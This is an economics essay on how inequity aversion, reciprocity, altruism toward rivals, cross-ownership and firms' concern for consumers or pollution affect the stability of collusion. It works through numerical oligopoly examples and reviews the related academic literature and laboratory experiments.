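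Repeated play could also explain the laboratory results, because selfish sellers also find a price agreement harder to sustain as their number grows. İriş and Santos-Pinto cite an experiment by Holt in which sellers colluded only when the same people stayed together throughout. When partners changed at random, the selfish equilibrium predicted behavior well. This result counts against inequity aversion as the main cause, because guilt should restrain output even when the partner is a stranger. However, lasting partners may also find it easier to settle on the same point in the range.

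It is also unclear how well results for individuals carry over to companies. In an experiment that İriş and Santos-Pinto cite, teams playing the role of a firm showed less inequity aversion than individuals did.

### When one firm has higher costs

Identical firms can avoid both guilt and envy by producing the same amount, but firms with different costs can't. Suppose firm 2's cost per unit is 24 higher than firm 1's. If both firms were selfish, firm 1 would produce 48 units and earn 2,304, while firm 2 would produce 24 units and earn 576. With β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, firm 1 produces less out of guilt and firm 2 produces more out of envy, so that each produces 36 units. Firm 1 then earns 1,728 and firm 2 earns 864.

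Total output is 72 in both cases, so buyers pay the same price, and the dislike of inequality doesn't affect them here. But it moves 12 units to the higher-cost firm, which raises total cost, and so lowers the firms' joint profit, by 12 × 24 = 288.

İriş and Santos-Pinto find that the firms equalize their profits completely when guilt and envy are strong enough relative to the cost difference, again with a range of possible outputs. They cite two experiments that fit this result. In Keser's, high-cost sellers earned more than predicted for selfish sellers, and low-cost sellers earned less. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, players in a duopoly with unequal costs often aimed for equal profits.

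### Why price competition leaves little room for fairness

When firms with identical products compete on price, inequity aversion usually changes nothing. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent still wins nearly the whole profit Π. Guilt reduces the value of that profit to (1 − β)Π, but each of n sellers who share the market gets only Π/n. A seller therefore gains from undercutting unless β is at least 1 − 1/n, and Santos-Pinto shows that the price stays above cost only if every seller meets this condition. The same high threshold applies to the monopoly outcome under Cournot competition.

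Fehr and Schmidt found a similar result for a market in which the buyer is also a player. Several sellers each offer the buyer a share of a fixed gain from trade, and the buyer can accept the best offer. The model predicts that the buyer gets the entire gain, however strong the sellers' envy or guilt. When Roth and colleagues ran this market in four countries with nine sellers, it reached that outcome after about five or six rounds.

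No seller can bring about an equal outcome alone. If one refuses to offer more, another will win the sale, and the inequality will be just as large. A seller who dislikes inequality would still rather win than lose.

When firms compete on price with differentiated products, guilt and envy can move prices again, just as a fixed rival weight can.

The two models also differ in whom the sellers compare themselves with. In Fehr and Schmidt's market, sellers compare themselves with the buyer as well as with each other. In Santos-Pinto's and İriş's models, sellers look only at each other's profits, so a seller who overcharges her customers feels no guilt as long as her competitor earns as much as she does. Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of comparison group "ultimately an empirical question".

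### Kindness for kindness, harm for harm

Unlike inequity aversion, which is a response to unequal results, reciprocity is a response to conduct. People reward those who treat them kindly and punish those who treat them badly, even when doing so leaves them worse off. In experiments where one seller chooses its output first, the second seller often produces more than its most profitable amount when the first has taken a large share of the market. This looks like punishment for a greedy move, but envy could also explain it.

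A reciprocal seller needs a standard for judging whether a rival is being kind. In Santos-Pinto's Cournot model, the standard is the output that a manager considers fair for the rival. The manager puts a positive weight on the rival's profit if the rival produces less than the fair output, and a negative weight if it produces more.

Suppose that in the linear market this weight changes by 1/30 for each unit. If both managers think that 46 units would be fair, they can settle at 36 each. Each sees the other as 10 units kinder than necessary, gives its profit a weight of 1/3, and produces less in return. If they think that only 35 units would be fair, they can settle at 45 each, with a weight of −1/3. If they think that the selfish output of 40 is fair, they still produce 40 each. Buyers therefore pay a higher price when the managers consider a larger output fair.

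Santos-Pinto calls the high-price outcome "collusive", using the word for any output below the selfish equilibrium. This outcome can arise in a single period without any agreement, but an observer who didn't know the managers' motives could not tell it from a cartel.

İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*, study firms that compete repeatedly. They find that reciprocity lowers the critical discount factor δ*, and so makes collusion easier to sustain, if firms regard the collusive price as kind and the punishment price as unkind or neutral. They prove this for price competition between differentiated products and note that it also holds when firms choose quantities.

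The effect works through all three payoffs in the formula δ* = (D − C)/(D − P). Suppose each firm in the linear market puts a weight of 1/3 on its rival's profit while the rival keeps to the collusive output of 30. Colluding is then worth C = 1,800 + 600 = 2,400. A firm that cheats does best by producing 40 units instead of the 45 that a selfish firm would produce. It earns 2,000 and its rival earns 1,500, so D = 2,000 + 500 = 2,500. The gain from cheating, D − C, is 100, compared with 225 for a selfish firm. In general, a weight of w multiplies the selfish firm's gain by (1 − w)², both here and in İriş and Santos-Pinto's example.

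Punishment also becomes harsher. If each firm resents the other's high output and gives the other's profit a weight of −1/3, both produce 45 units and earn 1,350. Subtracting a third of the other's profit leaves each firm with P = 1,350 − 450 = 900. The second and third rows below show how much easier collusion becomes.

| How each firm sees its rival | Weight while colluding | Weight during punishment | C | D | P | δ* |
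|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to its conduct | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| Collusion kind, punishment neutral | 1/3 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 0.11 |
| Collusion kind, punishment unkind | 1/3 | −1/3 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 900 | 0.06 |
| Collusion unkind, punishment neutral | −1/3 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | None |

Reciprocity can make collusion easier to sustain in repeated competition, even where it cannot change the price in a one-period game. When two firms with identical products compete on price, a cheater takes the whole market, and punishment then brings profits to zero. Selfish firms need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to collude, but if each puts a weight of 1/3 on a cooperating rival's profit, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough.

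These results depend on what sellers regard as kind, which İriş and Santos-Pinto assume and do not test. In their model, the weight a seller puts on a rival's profit always rises with the rival's price. Between the two sellers, price is a reasonable measure of kindness, since a high price leaves more customers for the other firm. But the punishment price is only what self-interested sellers would charge without any agreement, and a seller would find it unkind only after coming to expect a higher one.

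If firms regard even the punishment price as kind, the general result no longer holds, and reciprocity can make collusion either easier or harder. İriş and Santos-Pinto analyze a simpler case, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each firm can only cooperate or defect. Reciprocity still helps collusion in this case unless firms put a considerably higher weight on a defecting rival than on a cooperating one. With the linear market's profits at outputs of 30 and 40, the first weight would have to be more than 1.31 times the second for reciprocity to stop helping. In a real market, however, kind sellers can also soften the punishment by keeping prices up, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow.

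A bigger problem is that the scoring leaves out the effect on buyers. A seller could think badly of a competitor who charges the monopoly price because that price harms customers. In the last row of the table, each firm holds a colluding rival in low regard and gives its profit a weight of −1/3. Colluding is then worth 1,200 per period, less than the 1,600 from ordinary competition, so the firms can't sustain it however patient they are. They are as reciprocal as the firms in the second row, and the only difference is that they judge a high price by its effect on customers instead of its effect on themselves.

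İriş and Santos-Pinto acknowledge that they leave out any concern for consumers, and they cite evidence that this omission may undermine their prediction. The evidence comes from Engel's 2007 review of experiments, which found substantially less collusion when sellers knew their buyers were real people.

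## Whether sellers who care about each other can enforce a price agreement

Unlike a reciprocal seller, who stops caring about a rival who cheats, a seller with a constant rival weight keeps caring. A rival who expects mercy has less to fear from cheating, so this kind of concern might break up price agreements.

The argument comes from research on families. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) disputes the view that altruism makes a group better off. Bernheim and Stark argue that others can often exploit altruists, and that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Others may see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore her threats. Research in this tradition usually treats cooperation as good for everyone and weak enforcement as a drawback, but weak enforcement of a price agreement helps buyers.

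### Why altruists might punish too little

Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, imagines an island where neighbors sit in their gardens drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and each must either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into someone else's garden. Throwing it saves the thrower a walk, a benefit of between 0 and 1, and harms the neighbor by 1. The islanders can try to prevent littering by threatening that everyone who finishes later will throw a bottle into the offender's garden.

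Suppose each islander gives everyone else's welfare a weight of λ. A higher λ makes throwing a bottle less tempting, which Povey calls the temptation effect. It also makes islanders less willing to throw bottles at an offender (the willingness effect). Finally, it makes the punishment milder, because the offender places some value on the walks that the throwers save (the severity effect).

Suppose every length of walk is equally likely and islanders punish only when they would have thrown a bottle anyway, which is when skipping the walk is worth more than λ. The most tempting throw is then worth 1 − λ to the thrower, and the punishment costs the offender an expected (1 − λ)²(2 + λ)/2 per period. As λ approaches 1, the punishment shrinks much faster than the temptation. The discount factor needed to keep the island clean therefore rises from 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.62 at λ = 0.5 and 0.87 at λ =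 0.9.

Povey also considers harsher schemes, in which anyone who refuses to punish becomes the next target. A little altruism then helps, because islanders are less tempted to litter but still punish when they have to. Too much altruism still makes a clean island impossible. *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2012) shows that the best level always lies strictly between no altruism and full altruism, and the later paper calls this the "Goldilocks" level.

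In another game, cooperation can be hardest to sustain at intermediate levels of altruism. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) studies two players who repeatedly choose how much to give each other. If the cost of giving rises with the fourth power of the gift, the critical discount factor for full cooperation is 0.25 for selfish players, about 0.37 at λ = 0.3, and close to 1/3 when λ is almost 1. At λ = 0.05, players already give 37 percent of the efficient amount without any agreement, so they lose much less than selfish players do if an agreement ends. If the cost rises with the square of the gift, they give only 5 percent at the same λ, and more altruism always makes cooperation easier. The effect of altruism on enforcement thus depends on how much it changes behavior when there is no agreement.

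*Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a group whose members contribute to a common project and can then pay to punish anyone who gave too little. Members are unconditionally altruistic, but they also have a sense of reciprocity that makes them hostile toward free riders. Someone with reciprocity of 0.5 and altruism of 0.1 punishes anyone who gives less than 40 percent of the maximum. If altruism rises to 0.3, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Over a middle range of altruism, members give just enough to escape punishment, so more altruism lowers contributions.

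There is some evidence that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Russian adults who contributed more to a common project punished low contributors less.

A cartel's simplest punishment is a return to ordinary competition, which doesn't require any seller to give up profit to hurt another. If sellers are reluctant to punish each other, the only effect is a higher price during the punishment.

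### A permanent return to competition

In the linear market, suppose that both firms always put a weight of λ on each other's profit, with λ below 1. Under the monopoly agreement each produces 30 units and earns 1,800, so that

C = 1,800(1 + λ).

If one firm cheats while its rival still produces 30, it chooses the output q that maximizes (90 − q)(q + 30λ). Its best choice is q = 45 − 15λ, which gives

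D = 225(3 + λ)².

Both firms then return to the one-period equilibrium for good. Each produces 120/(3 + λ), and

P = 14,400(1 + λ)²/(3 + λ)².

The gain from cheating and the loss in each later period are therefore

D − C = 225(1 − λ)²,

C − P = 1,800(1 + λ)(1 − λ)²/(3 + λ)².

Since D − P is the sum of the two, the factor (1 − λ)² cancels from the critical discount factor:

δ* = (D − C)/(D − P) = (3 + λ)²/[(3 + λ)² + 8(1 + λ)].

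| Rival weight (λ) | One-period margin | Gain from cheating | Loss per period of punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 225.0 | 200.0 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 46.2 | 126.6 | 119.8 | 0.514 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.75 | 56.0 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 0.501 |

Bernheim and Stark's worry is partly justified, because the punishment at λ = 0.5 is just over a quarter as severe as for selfish firms. But the temptation to cheat shrinks slightly more than the punishment does, so concern for the rival makes the agreement very slightly easier to keep. As λ approaches 1, δ* falls toward 0.5.

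The result differs on the island because throwing a bottle is all or nothing. An altruistic islander values the throw less but cannot make it smaller, so the greatest temptation falls only in proportion to 1 − λ. An altruistic firm values each extra unit less and also cheats by a smaller amount, adding 15(1 − λ) units to its agreed output, so its temptation falls in proportion to (1 − λ)².

An agreement is harder to keep when a seller wishes her rival harm, since δ* is 0.61 at λ = −0.5. Such malice also lowers the one-period price.

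### When firms choose prices

Concern for the rival matters much more when two firms with identical products compete on price. If they split the monopoly profit Π, then C = (1 + λ)Π/2, D = Π and, because the one-period price still falls to cost, P = 0. This gives

δ* = (1 − λ)/2,

which falls from 0.5 for selfish firms to 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and approaches zero as λ approaches 1. Concern reduces the temptation and leaves the punishment price where it was, so the softy argument fails completely here.

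Markets with differentiated products can fall between these two cases. De Haas and Paha (2020), in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion*, use an example in which each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus a fraction of its rival's price. If that fraction is one half and production costs nothing, δ* falls from 0.53 for selfish firms to 0.34 when both have λ = 0.5. They expect shareholdings in rivals to undermine collusion more often in such markets than under Cournot competition, but shareholdings don't undermine it in their example when the two firms give each other equal weight.

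### What the theorems on cross-ownership require

Economists have mostly studied this question through cross-ownership, where firms or their owners hold shares in rivals without controlling them. Malueg published the main result for Cournot competition in 1992. *Quantifying the Coordinated Effects of Partial Horizontal Acquisitions* (Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos, 2017) describes his model as a repeated market with two identical firms, whose owners hold equal stakes in each other's firm and punish cheating with a permanent return to competition. Malueg found the same two opposing effects as in the linear market and concluded that the shape of demand determines which is stronger.

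Pal and Petrakis report in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* that larger stakes make collusion easier in Malueg's model whenever the demand curve is straight or concave. Their own formula for a straight demand curve matches the one above. If each owner holds a third of the other's firm, for example, λ is 0.5. De Haas (2019) reports in *Endogenous choice of minority shareholdings* that Malueg found stakes hinder collusion only when demand is convex, meaning the price falls steeply over the first units sold and more gently after that.

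Malueg's own demand curve shows how much convexity this takes. On that curve, the price is (1 − Q)ˣ, which is a straight line at x = 1 and becomes more convex as x rises. With no production costs and x = 2, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 still lowers δ*, from 0.502 to 0.491. At x = 10, the same increase raises δ*, but only from 0.462 to 0.470. For every x, δ* approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 1. So convex demand can make the softy argument correct, but the effect is very small in these examples.

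For price competition with identical products, Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, proved that a firm's purchase of a larger stake in a rival never hinders collusion. The purchase definitely makes collusion easier if three conditions hold:

- Every firm in the industry holds a stake in at least one rival.
- A firm with the strongest incentive to cheat has a direct or indirect stake in the buyer.
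- The firm whose shares the buyer acquires is not itself among those most tempted to cheat.

If any of these conditions fails, the purchase has no effect on collusion, because an agreement needs every member to keep to it. When n identical firms all have the same rival weight λ, the lowest discount factor at which they can collude is δ* = (1 − λ)(n − 1)/n. Three firms with λ = 0.5 can therefore collude at a discount factor of 1/3. But if one of them is selfish, that firm will keep to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 2/3, however much the other two care about their rivals.

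Gilo and colleagues acknowledge that the softer punishments Malueg describes can work against collusion, but they believe the reduced temptation to undercut the agreed price usually matters more in practice, because otherwise firms would have no incentive to invest in rivals. De Haas disagrees, arguing that firms may gain from owning shares in each other even if their cartel ends as a result, because those shares keep the competitive price up without the risk of a fine for price-fixing.

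### When only one seller cares

The softy argument is more persuasive when concern is unequal. Suppose that in the linear market firm 1 is selfish and firm 2 has λ = 0.5. In the one-period equilibrium, firm 1 produces 48 units and firm 2 produces 24. Firm 1 earns 2,304, while an equal share of the monopoly profit would give it only 1,800. Firm 1 would refuse an equal split no matter how patient it was, because it earns more by exploiting firm 2's restraint.

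De Haas and Paha show that this problem is more general. When firm 2's owner buys shares in firm 1, firm 2 competes less aggressively, which softens the punishment firm 1 would face for cheating. Firm 1 has acquired no stake in firm 2, so nothing reduces its temptation to cheat.

Brito and colleagues' estimates for the razor and razor blade industry are consistent with this. They simulated several real and hypothetical share purchases, including some that gave the buyer a share of a rival's profit but no control. After these purchases, the buyer's own firm had at least as much incentive to collude as before. The firm whose shares were bought and the other firms in the industry had no more incentive than before, and sometimes less.

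But the two firms in the example could agree on unequal shares. If firm 1 produces 40 units and firm 2 produces 20, both will keep to the agreement at a discount factor of about 0.51, which is lower than two selfish firms need. Pal and Petrakis model this kind of bargaining and find that larger average stakes can still undermine collusion, but only if the stakes are very unequal and bargaining power falls within a limited range. In their example, the owners hold 10 and 42 percent of each other's firms, and raising both stakes by one percentage point increases δ* from 0.51342 to 0.51346. Making the stakes more unequal, at 9 and 43 percent, raises it to 0.5166.

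Unequal concern is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for sellers who can't negotiate their shares, or who feel bound to split the market equally.

### Harsher punishments

Firms can punish each other more harshly than by permanently returning to competition. In a carrot-and-stick scheme, both firms flood the market for one period and then restore the cartel. Each has to produce more than it would like during that period, so its reluctance to hurt the other directly affects its willingness to carry out the punishment.

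Two selfish firms do best with a flood of 50 units each, which lowers δ* from 0.53 to 9/32, or 0.28. Two firms with λ = 0.5 would need a discount factor of 0.63 to use the same flood. This large increase comes from Povey's willingness effect. A firm that held back would raise the price on its rival's 50 units as well as its own, and it cares about both.

The firms can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller flood. Because they are less tempted to cheat, they need less of a deterrent, and about 38.6 units each is enough. The critical discount factor with the best flood of this kind is

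δ* = (3 + λ)²/[32(1 + λ)],

or 0.26 at λ = 0.5. The temptation and the punishment again shrink together. A rule that fixed the size of the flood in advance would make caring sellers worse at colluding, while sellers free to adjust it would do slightly better than selfish ones.

If production costs nothing, each firm can produce so much that the price falls to zero whatever the other does. Taking part in this costs a firm nothing, and concern for the rival can't make the outcome less severe. The critical discount factor drops from 1/8 for selfish firms to 1/48 at λ = 0.5.

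All of these punishments hurt the firm that carries them out, so after someone cheats, both firms may prefer to forgive and start again. Povey assumes that the islanders resist this temptation. When the punishment is a permanent return to competition, caring sellers have less to gain from forgiveness than selfish ones do. Restoring the cartel is worth 200 per period to a selfish firm and 55 to a firm with λ = 0.5.

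### Fines, and the price when an agreement fails

Concern for rivals undermines an agreement most when colluding firms risk outside punishment. De Haas and Paha add a competition authority that may detect the cartel in any period and fine both firms. They find that this makes shareholdings in rivals more likely to destabilize collusion, even when demand is not convex or when firms with identical products compete on price.

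In the linear market, suppose that each period of collusion carries a 1 percent chance of a fine of 2,000 for each firm, or an expected fine of 20. If the firms punish cheating by returning permanently to competition, this risk raises δ* from 0.53 to 0.56 for selfish firms, but from 0.51 to 0.69 for firms with λ = 0.5. Firms with λ = 0.75 would not collude at all, because each would earn only 8 more per period than in ordinary competition, which is less than the expected fine.

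Buyers gain little when the firms with λ = 0.75 give up the cartel, because the margin falls only from the monopoly level of 60 to the one-period level of 56. The firms give up the cartel because these two margins are so close. If selfish firms give up a cartel, the margin falls from 60 to 40.

The same thing can happen without a fine. If the discount factor is 0.5 and the only punishment is a permanent return to competition, neither selfish firms nor firms with λ = 0.5 can sustain the monopoly agreement in the linear market. The selfish firms then set a margin of 40, and the firms that care about each other set a margin of 51.4. An authority would find no cartel in either market, but buyers would pay more where the firms care about each other.

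## Firms that count consumer surplus

Two firms that care about each other charge more than selfish firms, with or without an agreement. If they care about their customers instead, they charge less when they compete, but they can still gain by agreeing to charge more.

Economists give a positive consumer weight θ to private firms that practice corporate social responsibility, a commitment to people other than their shareholders. They also give one to state-owned firms in a mixed oligopoly, a market where public and private firms compete. Firms may care about consumers out of conviction, under public pressure or to win market share, but the models below take θ as given.

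### What an agreement does to the price

Suppose that both firms in the linear market have the same θ and put no weight on each other's profit. If they compete, they produce 240/(3 − 2θ) units in total. If they agree on the output that maximizes the sum of their objectives, they maximize

Q(120 − Q) + θQ².

The consumer term is twice as large as in either firm's own objective, because both firms count the same buyers. One more unit changes the sum by 120 − 2Q + 2θQ, which is zero at

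Q = 60/(1 − θ).

| Consumer weight (θ) | Output, competing | Margin, competing | Output, agreement | Margin, agreement | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | 96 | 24 | 80 | 40 | 0.543 |
| 0.4 | 109.1 | 10.9 | 100 | 20 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 133.3 | −13.3 | 150 | −30 | 0.591 |

At θ = 0.25, the agreement cuts output from 96 to 80 units, which is what selfish competitors would produce. Buyers lose everything they had gained from the firms' concern for them. The price is no higher than selfish competitors would charge, so an authority using that price as its benchmark would find nothing wrong.

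At θ = 0.5, the firms gain nothing by colluding. When one firm produces another unit, the other loses Q/2 in profit but values the buyers' gain at θQ, which is also Q/2 when θ = 0.5. Above 0.5, each firm wants the other to produce more, so an agreement would raise output. With constant costs, firms in this range sell at a loss, so the last row could only describe firms with another source of money, such as subsidized public firms.

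With *n* firms, this turning point is θ = 1/n. Five firms need a weight of only 0.2, because an agreement between them counts the same buyers' surplus five times, once for each firm. Below that weight, they still gain by restricting output. This fits the argument in *Antitrust in the Not-for-Profit Sector* (Philipson and Posner, 2009) that, under plausible assumptions and with possible exceptions, nonprofits have the same incentives to restrain trade as businesses do.

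These results assume that the firms bargain over everything they care about. If their representatives bargained over profit alone, they would choose the monopoly output of 60. At θ = 0.25, each firm values that outcome at 2,250 and ordinary competition at 2,304, so neither would want the deal. Two firms will reject the monopoly price whenever θ is between about 0.22 and 0.5, even though both would prefer a milder agreement to competition.

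### Whether the firms keep the agreement

The critical discount factor follows from the same steps as before. If the firms punish cheating with a permanent return to competition, the gain from cheating and the loss in each later period are

D − C = 450(1 − 2θ)²/[(2 − θ)(1 − θ)²],

C − P = 1,800(1 − 2θ)²/[(1 − θ)(3 − 2θ)²].

The factor (1 − 2θ)² cancels, which leaves

δ* = (3 − 2θ)²/[(3 − 2θ)² + 4(2 − θ)(1 − θ)].

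Concern for consumers makes collusion only slightly harder to sustain, because two large effects nearly cancel. Consumers benefit from both cheating and punishment, so a firm that counts their surplus finds any given agreement more tempting to break and the punishment less painful. At θ = 0.1, the firms would need a discount factor of 0.70 to keep output at 60 units, compared with 0.53 for selfish firms. But they would prefer to agree on 66.7 units, which is closer to what they would produce without an agreement. This reduces the temptation to cheat, so they can sustain that output with a discount factor of 0.534.

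Lambertini and Tampieri (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms' Ability to Collude*, studied a Cournot duopoly in which firms can count both consumer surplus and environmental damage. They found that the consumer weight is pro-competitive whether firms punish cheating with a permanent return to competition or with the most effective punishment. In the linear market, the carrot-and-stick scheme gives a similar result. With the best one-period flood, δ* rises from 0.28 for selfish firms to 0.30 at θ = 0.25 and 0.32 at θ = 0.4.

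The effect is much larger when firms with identical products compete on price. At θ = 0.25, the firms would again like to agree on a margin of 40, which each of them values at 2,400. A firm that undercuts by a cent takes the other's sales as well, and its payoff rises to 4,000. Punishment brings the price down to cost, but this gives buyers a surplus of 7,200, which each firm values at 1,800. The critical discount factor is therefore 1,600/2,200, or 0.73, compared with 0.5 for selfish firms. In general it is

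δ* = 1/[1 + (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)],

which approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.5. A more modest agreement helps only a little. At θ = 0.25, the firms can't sustain any price above cost with a discount factor below 2/3.

Concern for the rival has the opposite effect from concern for customers in this market. A price war hurts the rival and helps customers, so a seller who cares about her rival has more reason to fear one than a seller who cares about her customers.

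### When an agreement benefits buyers

Cunha and Mota (2020) extended the analysis to products that differ in *Coordinated Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, which is also a chapter of Mota's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Collusion* (2020). In their model, two private firms choose quantities, and the cost of each further unit rises with output. A parameter γ describes how the firms' products are related. It is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated products, and negative for complements, which people like to use together. The firms punish cheating by competing forever. Cunha and Mota consider only values of θ at which both firms make a profit.

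When both firms have the same θ, a higher θ makes collusion harder to sustain at every value of γ. For identical products, δ* rises from 0.516 at θ = 0 to 0.545 at θ = 0.5.

Cunha and Mota use the word "collusion" for any joint choice of output, even one that lowers the price. By their formulas, such a choice raises output, and so benefits buyers, when

θ > γ/(1 + γ).

For identical products the threshold is 0.5, as in the linear market. For products with γ = 0.5 it falls to 1/3, because a firm loses less when its rival sells more of a product that isn't a close substitute, but still values the buyers' gain. If the products are complements, even selfish firms would agree to produce more, because each firm's sales increase demand for the other's product.

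Rising costs let firms charge less than the cost of their last unit and still make a profit on the earlier, cheaper ones. With identical products, firms can do this only up to θ = 0.625, so an agreement that benefits buyers is also profitable only when θ is between 0.5 and 0.625. With γ = 0.5, the range is wider, from 1/3 to 2/3. These conditions are demanding, because a firm with θ = 0.5 would give up a dollar of its profit to make its own or its rival's customers two dollars better off.

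Cunha and Mota also report that, when θ > γ/(1 + γ), collusion becomes easier as the products become closer substitutes. This is the same inequality as above, so the result applies only to agreements that benefit buyers.

### When only one firm counts consumers

Suppose that in the linear market firm 1 has θ = 0.25 and firm 2 is selfish. If they compete, firm 1 produces 54.5 units and firm 2 produces 32.7, at a margin of 32.7. Firm 1 earns 1,785, more than the 1,600 it would earn if it were selfish, because firm 2 responds to its higher output by producing less. Firm 2 earns only 1,071.

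The output that maximizes the sum of their objectives is now 120/(2 − θ), or 68.6 units, and the margin is 51.4. Firm 2 would accept half of that output and earn 1,763. Firm 1 would refuse, because the value of its whole objective would fall from 2,737 to 2,351. It rejects an equal split whenever θ is above about 0.08. The firm that cares about consumers is therefore the one that turns down equal shares, whereas the selfish firm did so when one firm cared about its rival.

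Unequal shares can solve this problem. The last essay in Mota's thesis studies a public retailer that counts consumer surplus and a private one that doesn't. They buy from the same supplier and bargain over output so that each gains equally from the agreement. If the supplier's unit cost is constant, it charges them the same price whether or not they collude, and the retailers' problem is the same as in the linear market. With θ = 0.25, firm 1 would produce 44.8 units and firm 2 23.8, and each would value the agreement at about 153 more than competition.

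Buyers pay more under this agreement at every θ below 1, because it counts only one firm's concern for them. At θ = 0.25, output falls from 87.3 to 68.6 units. The public firm's concern also makes the cartel harder to sustain. The selfish firm has more reason to cheat than the public one, and the minimum discount factor that keeps it in the agreement rises from 0.529 at θ = 0 toward 0.654 as θ approaches 1.

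Another essay in the thesis, written with João Correia-da-Silva and Joana Pinho, reaches a more favorable result for identical products when each further unit costs more to make. The public firm in this model gives consumer surplus a weight of μ and its own profit a weight of 1 − μ, so θ = μ/(1 − μ). An agreement raises total output when θ is between about 0.64 and 1, for example by about 7 percent at θ = 0.67.

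The benefit comes from moving some production from the public firm to the private firm. In competition, the public firm produces so much that its last units are expensive, while the private firm produces less and could make those units at lower cost. At θ = 1, the firms produce the same total under the agreement as in competition but divide it equally, which lowers their combined costs by a fifth. The benefit therefore depends on marginal costs rising with output as well as on the public firm's concern for consumers. At θ = 0.67, the agreement is also harder to sustain, requiring a discount factor of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for two selfish firms.

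Public firms do join cartels. In 2010, the European Commission fined eleven air cargo carriers, three of them partly state-owned, for fixing prices. In 2019, Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks, including the state-owned CGD, a total of 225 million euros for exchanging sensitive commercial information. Mota cites these cases as a reason to study mixed cartels, but they don't show what the public firms were trying to achieve. A state-owned bank may simply maximize profit, and even one that cares about its customers can gain from an agreement that harms them.

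A public firm can also affect a cartel that it doesn't join. Mota cites two studies that reach opposite conclusions about this effect. Colombo (2016) found that more public ownership of the outside firm may help private firms collude, because that firm tends to expand, which makes the punishment for cheating harsher. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2018) found that privatizing the public firm always makes it easier for the private firms to collude.

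### Concern about pollution

Firms might also care about the pollution they cause. In Lambertini and Tampieri's model, the effect of this concern depends on how patient the firms are. If they are patient enough, they can collude fully by choosing the output that maximizes their joint objective. Otherwise they collude partially, restricting output only as far as the threat of punishment allows. Lambertini and Tampieri found that concern for the environment has no effect on full collusion but an anti-competitive effect on partial collusion.

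The linear market shows how this can happen. Suppose neither firm counts consumers, but each counts 12 of damage for every unit that either makes. If they compete, each produces 36 units at a margin of 48. Under full collusion, each produces 24 units at a margin of 72. Compared with selfish firms, the gain from cheating rises from 225 to 324 and the loss per period of punishment from 200 to 288. Both are 1.44 times as large, so δ* is still 9/17.

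Now suppose the discount factor is 0.4, too low for full collusion. The firms choose the highest margin at which neither would cheat, given that cheating leads to permanent competition.

| What each firm counts besides its own profit | Margin, competing | Margin, partial collusion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 54.9 | 14.9 |
| A quarter of consumer surplus | 24 | 35.5 | 11.5 |
| Pollution damage of 12 per unit | 48 | 65.9 | 17.9 |

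A collusive agreement stops each firm from producing units that the other would rather it didn't. Compared with a selfish firm, a firm that counts consumer surplus objects less to its rival's output, while one that counts pollution objects more, because each extra unit lowers its profit and adds pollution. Concern for outsiders therefore blocks collusion only if collusion hurts those outsiders.

A firm can care about both groups, and Lambertini and Tampieri find that the two weights are complements under partial collusion. In the linear market, if firms start counting damage of 12 per unit, they must also give consumers a weight of about 0.18 to keep the partial cartel's output at its previous 65 units.

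This cartel benefits the people who breathe the air, but it lowers total welfare net of the damage if the true damage is 24 per unit. That welfare is highest at a margin of 24, and competition already produces a margin of 48. Partial collusion would improve on competition only if the true damage were above about 57 per unit.

Competition authorities face a version of this question when firms ask to cooperate to help the environment. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow some sustainability agreements if the improvements are large enough and also benefit consumers (Gomez Martinez and Onderstal, 2024, *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility*). One worry is that firms would use such talks to agree to do less. In Schinkel and Treuren's model, firms do this when they agree directly on their level of social responsibility. If they agree only on output, they make more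 effort, but total welfare in the market falls. Welfare in the market is always higher if a regulator requires the extra effort and the firms keep competing.

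## Laboratory markets in which the consumer is a real person

Experiments can test whether people in the role of sellers care about their customers, but in most laboratory markets a computer does the buying, so a high price hurts nobody. In Engel's review, the experiments with human buyers showed less collusion, but they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Cotten, Li and Santore (2020), in *Social Preferences and Collusion*, compared two versions of a market in which two sellers met repeatedly and chose how much to produce. The consumer was a human participant in one version and a robot in the other. The human consumer made no decisions, but she earned money unless the sellers successfully colluded at low quantities. Sellers produced the collusive quantities less often and earned lower profits when the consumer was human.

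The consumer was passive, so fear of her reaction can't explain the result. Inequity aversion between sellers, one proposed explanation for behavior in laboratory duopolies, can't explain it either, because sellers who compare their profits only with each other's would behave the same way in both versions.

### Separating concern for buyers from concern for the rival

Measuring how prosocial sellers are and checking whether the prosocial ones charge less may seem simpler, but it can mislead because prosocial people may also care about the other seller. Suppose two sellers in the linear market compete for a single period, and each has λ = 0.4 and θ = 0.2. Their margin is 40, the same as for two selfish sellers, because the two kinds of concern cancel. A researcher who compared the two pairs would find the same prices and might wrongly infer that the prosocial sellers don't care about buyers.

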